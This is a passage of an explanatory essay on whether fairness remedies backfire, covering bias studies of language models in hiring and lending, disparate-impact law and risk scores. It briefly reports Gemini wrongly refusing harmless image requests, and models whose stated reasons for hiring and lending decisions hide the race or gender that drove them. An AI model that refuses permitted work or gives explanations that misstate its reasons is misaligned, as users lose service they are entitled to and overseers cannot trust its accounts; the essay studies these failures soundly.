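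To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models overtly linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain. The researchers say that feedback training worsens the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes. That is true, but the gap grew because the overt stereotypes improved, so this is not a cobra effect. (The two models may also differ in ways other than feedback.)

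Work from 2026 suggests that models still handle the dialect badly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested preferred standard English when continuing a text written in the dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found stereotyped content about African Americans expressed in very positive terms. The training data may be one cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean it remove a disproportionate amount of African American language, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. These results concern how models write, so they don't settle whether current models would still convict more of the dialect's speakers.

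### Training that makes race harder to notice

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training can increase covert bias. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3 before and after the training that makes it safe and helpful, so both versions had learned from the same original text. In the overt test, the model rated statements such as one linking "black" to "revolver". In the covert test, it paired the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts and matched the overt and covert ones in length, wording and content.

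| Test | Unbiased result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a stereotype about "black" | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model avoids stereotypes when it represents the topic as race, but interprets an ambiguous "black" as a colour. To test this, they copied a smaller Llama model's internal activity for "black" and "white" into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Activity from the trained version pushed the answer towards colour, while activity from the untrained version did not strongly favour either.

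The researchers then reduced bias by making race more prominent in the model, much as information about race helps reduce bias in some predictive models. Replacing the smaller model's activity for "black" and "white" with its activity from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples in which the words clearly meant race reduced them to 42.4%. Retraining only the early layers also reduced overt bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%, while the share of questions without a clear answer rose only from 0.7% to 3.7%.

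But if the trained model reads "black" as a colour, its pairings may be weak evidence of how it treats Black people. English has long used the colour for gloom and guilt, as in "black mark". Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, less often than random pairing would. The training had a cobra effect on word pairings, and the before-and-after comparison makes the cause unusually clear, but nothing in these results suggests that the training made decisions about people worse.

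### The value of less overt bias

Defenders of this training can reply that reducing overt bias is a benefit in itself. Most people who use a chatbot never ask it to choose between job applicants, but an answer that calls a group lazy still harms them by insulting some and may spread the prejudice to others. If overt stereotypes improve and covert ones stay about the same, as in the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the training is a net benefit. Developers may also be able to reduce both kinds of bias at once, as Sun and colleagues did.

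This seems right as long as nobody treats good results on overt tests as proof of fair decisions. Hofmann and colleagues warn that developers and users may do so. An employer might replace human screeners with a model because it writes nothing offensive. The model's covert bias would then affect more applicants than if it had been openly prejudiced and the employer had kept the human screeners. How often this happens is unknown.

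### Tests that penalise knowing about differences

A fairness test can also mislead by treating every distinction between groups as prejudice. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. Yet some differences are real or legally relevant. The US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may require its director to be Jewish.

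Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They score a model on two measures:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none belongs)

The hypothetical results below show how telling a model to be unbiased can improve its score on the usual kind of test but make it less accurate.

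| | Before the instruction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct distinctions, of 1,000 called for | 600 | 300 |
| Distinctions drawn in the other 1,000 questions | 200 | 60 |
| Difference awareness | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Contextual awareness | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Score on a test with only the second kind of question | 80% | 94% |
| Correct answers overall | 70% | 62% |

Of the ten real models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored highest on popular existing tests, at least 0.95 out of 1. They seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures, where guessing would give about 0.33. The researchers then added four published anti-bias instructions to the prompts of three larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation would now deny it. The exception was a set of questions about which religious groups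 could claim asylum, perhaps because the instructions made the models less likely to refuse both groups.

Half of the sets contain value judgements, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, and people can reasonably reject the answers that count as correct. The instructions also did harm, though less, on the sets about facts and law, where the answers are harder to dispute. Encouraging models to notice differences did not solve the problem, because they then drew more distinctions where none belonged.

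Google had the same difficulty with images. In February 2024 it added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that could draw people, and about three weeks later it switched that ability off. Raghavan (2024) gives the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players, for example, would produce people of various ethnicities. But the tuning also affected requests that clearly called for a particular kind of person, including people from history. Wang and colleagues mention pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Over time the model also became far more cautious than Google intended, and it wrongly treated some harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

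The post by Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gives no figures. The tuning may well have worked for pictures of football players, and inaccurate history is a different harm from the narrow range of faces that the tuning was meant to correct. The refusals are closer to a cobra effect, because if Gemini would not draw some group at all, that group was worse represented than before. The post doesn't say which requests Gemini refused or how often.

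### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants can tell it not to discriminate, and earlier studies found that this works. Karvonen and Marks (2025) first confirmed the result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave real information technology résumés names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and found almost no gap in interview rates when they used four different anti-bias instructions.

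The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions stayed the same, but gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. In one model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Meta's description of its culture contained phrases about diversity, but removing them made little difference.

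The gaps were hard to predict. With Meta's description in the prompt, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to give their reasons first, and came back when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the model's explanations would not have exposed the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or gender did, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" because her skills from government work were transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because of his government background.

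The main tests all included an anti-bias instruction, so they show that the instructions failed to prevent bias but not whether the instructions made it worse. The results are evidence that such instructions are unreliable and that a test can be too simple to reveal this.

### Correcting the model from inside

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal activity. They fed each model texts that differed in race or gender and averaged its activity for each group. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction that represents, for example, race. During screening, their program replaces each vector of activity v with

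v − (v · u − b)u

where u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the groups. If texts about white people average 3 along this direction and texts about Black people average 1, every value becomes 2.

The correction brought all gaps below 2.5 points, and most below 1. It also reduced a bias towards candidates who listed a historically Black college, a clue to race that remains after an employer deletes names. The technique resembles the one that failed to remove gender from word vectors, but Karvonen and Marks judged theirs by interview decisions rather than by the direction itself. Their technique is nearly the opposite of Sun and colleagues' remedy, which strengthened the model's representation of race. Each remedy may be right for its own task, since the two studies used very different ones.

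The correction lowered scores on a broad exam of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic tests, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowered Mistral Small's from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the rise for Gemma-3 12B. Raising white candidates to the level of Black ones across a 12-point gap would lift the average by only 6 points, so the correction probably made this model more lenient towards everyone. Applying the correction also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give.

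### Hiring and lending tests from 2026

Later tests find hiring bias in the same direction, but the gaps are mostly smaller. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, somewhat more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 models released since, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

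Gao and colleagues think that changes in training after 2023 first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. This is plausible, though they had only one model from before those changes. If they are right, the training overshot, but it did not produce a cobra effect in most models, because all but one of the later racial gaps were smaller than GPT-3.5's.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for biases that models leave out of their stated reasons. Across hiring, lending and university admissions, all 22 gender biases they found favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic ones favoured minorities. Many of these findings overlap because the researchers tested the same bias in several ways. In hiring, they used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points. In lending, three models also favoured applicants with good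 English and two favoured a formal tone, which a test that changes only names would miss. The direction of bias can also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations of candidates reproduced the gendered language of advertisements for male-dominated jobs.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found bias in the other direction in mortgage decisions. The study used 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Four small models assessed each application twice, once with the true neighbourhood figures and once with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same urban area with a similar relative income. Three of the models refused the first version significantly more often. The largest gap, 20.6 points, was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and came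 from Llama-3.1-8B. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, the same model had favoured Black names more than any other, so a bank that relied on that result would have expected bias in the wrong direction.

The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points, under different instructions.

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
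|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. This study can show a cobra effect because it includes a version with no instruction, and it found one in some combinations of model and instruction. Other combinations helped, and a lender could not have predicted from the wording which result to expect. The prompts lacked credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. They also used a format that three of the models had not been trained on, which may have weakened or distorted the effect of the instructions.

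The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusal. The models had to choose from nine standard reasons, the vaguest of which is "Other". They gave this reason significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood in 20 of 60 comparisons without an instruction, and in 35 with the general instruction to be fair. "Other" doesn't tell applicants what to correct or contest, whereas those told they have too much debt can pay some off or dispute the figure.

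## How to judge a claim that a remedy will backfire

In tests, some instructions to be fair made language models' mortgage decisions more unequal. Critics of fairness rules can cite such results, but people were predicting that reforms would backfire long before anyone ran tests. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman traced three arguments against reform through two centuries, from the French Revolution to the welfare state. The perversity argument is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve, which is what happens in a cobra effect. The futility argument is that the reform will change nothing, and the jeopardy argument is that it will damage something valuable that earlier reformers achieved.

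Hirschman accepted that reforms sometimes backfire, but thought this much rarer than opponents of reform claimed. The argument is convenient for opponents because it lets them share a reform's aim and still oppose it, and because a good story about incentives can pass for evidence. Hirschman also noticed that the claim that a reform will backfire conflicts with the claim that it will change nothing, since the first assumes that society reacts strongly to interference and the second that it barely reacts. He found similar habits among reformers, who tend to predict disaster if nobody acts.

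### What the claim has to establish

Someone who predicts that people will game a fairness measure until it does harm relies on four premises:

1. People can change the number more cheaply than the problem.
2. Those who can change it gain by doing so.
3. Nothing else checks them.
4. The resulting harm exceeds the remedy's benefit.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
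| Changing the number is cheaper | Results bunch just inside a limit, as in Texas special education | An independent measure of the problem improves along with the number |
| Changing it pays | Ratings, money or lawsuits depend on the number | Nobody acts on the number |
| Nothing else checks it | The people harmed don't know about the rule and can't appeal | Auditors catch the shortcut, or a law penalises it |
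| The harm is larger | The protected group does worse than similar people without the remedy | The group gains in spite of the gaming |

The first three premises only give a reason to expect gaming. If the allegations about sham interviews at Wells Fargo are true, all three held there, yet nobody has shown that fewer women or minority candidates got jobs. The fourth premise requires a comparison with what would have happened without the remedy, and that comparison is usually missing. Even when a remedy does cause harm, that may be a reason to design it better. For example, separate advertising budgets reached more people than Meta's own correction did.

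Some remedies backfire even when no one games them, as the bans on credit checks seem to have done. A critic of such a ban has to show that the lost information mattered more for the protected group than for others.

### The claim that liability leads to quotas

A current American dispute over disparate-impact liability depends on these premises. To win such a case, a worker first has to show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker has to show that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

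President Trump argued against disparate-impact liability in an executive order of April 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). He claimed that any difference in outcomes can create a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, with potentially crippling costs, so businesses have to "consider race and engage in racial balancing". He also claimed that businesses avoid useful tests, so applicants miss the jobs that suit them best. This is a clear example of the perversity argument, since on Trump's account a law against discrimination ends up requiring it.

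Besides giving such enforcement low priority, the order told federal agencies to review pending cases on jobs, credit and housing and to start repealing regulations. Several changes followed:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its rules on unintended disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.
- On 29 June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).
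- In July the OPM, the government's personnel office, removed references to the 1978 selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, from federal hiring regulations.
- The same month, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that fall harder on one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, as ABC News reports in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
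- In August the Federal Trade Commission cut back its use of the doctrine too, according to Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*.
- In October the EEOC revoked its guidance on criminal records in hiring, which Law360 covers in *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

The EEOC plans to withdraw only the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the commission had not issued one when the article appeared. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines in their own way.

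Disparate-impact liability survives because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the job-discrimination law, in 1991, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still sue, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Truth About Disparate Impact and Equity*. Many states have similar laws, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*.

### Evidence on quotas

The fullest legal argument for the quota claim is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the rest of the executive branch but whose opinions do not bind the courts. The opinion's main example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded a promotion exam for fear of a lawsuit. The opinion argues that the city acted on race even though it had no strong reason to expect to lose a disparate-impact case. The city's loss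 in *Ricci* might suggest that the law already prevents such conduct, but the opinion's point is fair because employers respond to what they fear. The same fear may explain why Connecticut promoted Black candidates shortly before the *Teal* trial.

Two cases don't show how common this is, and the order includes no estimate. The threat also seems smaller than the order implies. Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair whose law firm represents workers, told Axios for *The latest blow to civil rights in the workplace* (2025) that disparate impact is very difficult to prove. Employers can win if they have a legitimate, merit-based reason for a policy. According to another article in the National Law Review, scholars have found the doctrine a fairly limited tool for plaintiffs.

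The third premise is the weakest, because hiring by quota is itself illegal discrimination. Suppose an employer's test produces a racial gap, and keeping the test unchanged carries a 2% chance of losing a $5 million case, an expected cost of $100,000. A study to prove that the test predicts job performance would cost $60,000 and remove that risk. A quota would remove the gap without a study, but a rejected applicant might sue and win $4 million. The quota is the cheapest choice if the chance of that is 1%, an expected cost of $40,000, but the most expensive if the chance is 3%, an expected cost of $120,000.

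Two recent changes have probably made quotas riskier for employers, even where disparate-impact liability remains. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that majority-group workers need no more evidence than other workers to bring a discrimination case. Employers have since lost the defence based on the affirmative-action guidelines.

The quota argument is stronger against the 1978 guidelines than against the liability itself. The guidelines reward a balanced total, but *Teal* established that a balanced total is no defence in court. In 1989 the Supreme Court addressed its worry about quotas by requiring workers to identify the specific practice that causes a gap.

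Researchers could test the claim by checking whether employers' selection ratios bunch just above 0.8, as Texas districts bunched just below 8.5%. They could also compare states that have their own disparate-impact laws with states that don't as federal enforcement recedes. Bunching would be evidence of racial balancing, but researchers would still need to know whether liability had caused more discrimination than it prevented.

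### The defence of disparate-impact liability

Defenders claim that the remedy removes barriers that serve no purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an electricity company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately shut out Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, so a law that banned only intentional discrimination would have left the requirements in place. The Supreme Court struck them down as "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers".

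The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case differently. Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect, so there was at least a serious risk that it was hiding an intent to discriminate. In the office's view, liability is constitutional only as a way to expose practices that are probably intentional discrimination. Under that view, an employer would need only a rational reason for a practice, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and even high school diploma requirements are job-related.

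That reading fits predictive models poorly, because their designers may not know that their data are biased. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of advocacy groups, argues in *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) that the present liability gives developers a reason to test and correct their systems. This is plausible, since companies already search for less discriminatory models partly to protect themselves in court. But if defenders of this liability argue that it creates little pressure for quotas because workers rarely win these cases, they must accept that it also creates little pressure to remove barriers.

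The evidence supports a limited version of the quota claim, that fear of liability has led some employers to make decisions by race. It does not show that the liability has increased discrimination overall. A prediction that repeal will increase discrimination also needs evidence of the overall effect, and the repeal is too recent for that evidence to exist.

### When the cost of fairness is itself mismeasured

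Critics of fairness rules often measure the harm as lost accuracy. In criminal justice, they take this loss to mean that more people who are dangerous go free. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) object that "accuracy" here means success at predicting rearrest, while the public cares about new crimes, especially violent ones.

In ProPublica's data on COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, Black defendants had scores 12% to 19% higher than other defendants with similar records and backgrounds. A simple model trained on the data widened the disparity. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

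Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then required equal selection rates and checked the results against later arrests.

| | Ordinary model | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly labelled high risk | 63 | 2 |
| Other defendants wrongly labelled high risk | 27 | 1 |
| Black defendants labelled low risk but rearrested | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants labelled low risk but rearrested | 124 | 171 |

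(The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. The table follows the sense that fits its discussion of these results.)

Judged by rearrest records, the fairness rule wrongly labels 87 fewer people high-risk but misses 190 more who were rearrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this comparison overstates the rule's harm, because police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. They cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. A person who is rearrested may therefore be no more dangerous than one who is not.

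Whether the argument works depends on how much of the recorded gap is due to bias. Records might show that 30 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants were rearrested. If 40 in each group reoffended, and police caught three quarters of the Black offenders and half of the white ones, equal selection rates would correct an error. If instead 60 Black and 40 white defendants reoffended, and police caught half of each group, the records would look the same, but equal selection rates would introduce an error. If bias explains only part of the gap, a rule that removes the whole gap goes too far.

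The argument therefore holds only if arrests exaggerate the difference between the groups for the crimes that matter, and the correction is about as large as the exaggeration. Drug arrests are good evidence of exaggeration for drug offences, but not for violence. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite research that found no racial difference in violent crime after accounting for neighbourhood and poverty. That finding helps to refute the idea that race causes crime, but a court's tool predicts what people will do in their actual circumstances.

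The constrained model gave only three wrong high-risk labels in total, so it probably labelled hardly anyone high risk. Much of the change in the table may therefore come from labelling fewer people high risk overall. A better test would hold the number of high-risk labels constant.

The article makes a similar argument about mortgages, using a 2023 study of US applications. In that study, a fairness rule raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Accuracy meant agreement with lenders' past decisions, which may have been biased. But the new approvals could lead to defaults that hurt borrowers and lenders, and we can't tell from past decisions how many.

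### Replacing the target

A designer who knows that the recorded outcome is wrong can look for a better one instead of forcing the results to be equal. The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied one such product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The product did not use race and predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.

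The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit comparing its predictions with recorded costs would have found little wrong. But at the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this difference, the Black share of automatically referred patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

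Equal selection rates would have brought in more Black patients, but the software would still have ranked them by cost. Suppose one Black patient has five illnesses but rarely sees a doctor and costs $6,000 a year, while another has two illnesses and costs $9,000. The software would choose the second, even though the first probably needs more help.

The researchers trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The software's developer worked with the researchers to repeat the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. A version that predicted health as well as cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

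Recorded illnesses are still a proxy for need, and missed diagnoses can distort the record, as happened in the diabetes data. Hospitals could also record more diagnoses if that brought them more money. The new target is better because it is closer to the goal, and the researchers checked it against measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in a statistical gap, not in illness. The researchers announced an unpaid collaboration with the developer, which press reports identified as Optum, to build the change into a later version. Little public evidence shows how many hospitals adopted it, or whether more Black patients got help and stayed healthier as a result.

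### Whether the statistics matter

Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist who co-wrote the fairness textbook quoted at the start, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. On this view, fairness is a property of the whole system that makes decisions, including its officials, appeals and budget, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error.

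Narayanan gives a persuasive example from Kentucky. When the state introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in rural, mostly white counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release, so the scores did not cause the gap, and no one could have predicted it by auditing them.

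An algorithm can also pass a fairness test and be useless. A German investigation found that a video-interview tool scored the same applicant much higher when a bookshelf appeared in the background. Even if such a tool rated every group equally, applicants would still have to perform for a machine that measures nothing relevant. Narayanan calls fairness work on such products "a bandage for a bandage", because the tool itself only covers up a broken hiring process.

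In Hirschman's terms, this is mostly a futility argument. Some scholars go further and claim that small fixes make things worse by delaying deeper reform, but Narayanan admits this is hard to test. He also concedes that public pressure has led to some real repairs, including to Meta's advertising system.

The objection is stronger when people's decisions can change how a score affects the outcome. Kentucky's judges could ignore the scores. In the hospital programme, the highest scores led to automatic referral, and doctors who reviewed the remaining patients corrected only a small part of the bias, so changing the formula could make a large difference. In kidney care, a new equation and restored waiting time led to more transplants for Black patients.

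Narayanan also wants designers to question limits they usually take for granted, such as the number of places in a programme. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending money on helping more people does more good than spending it on identifying the neediest more accurately. For a hospital, that could mean hiring more nurses before buying a better model.
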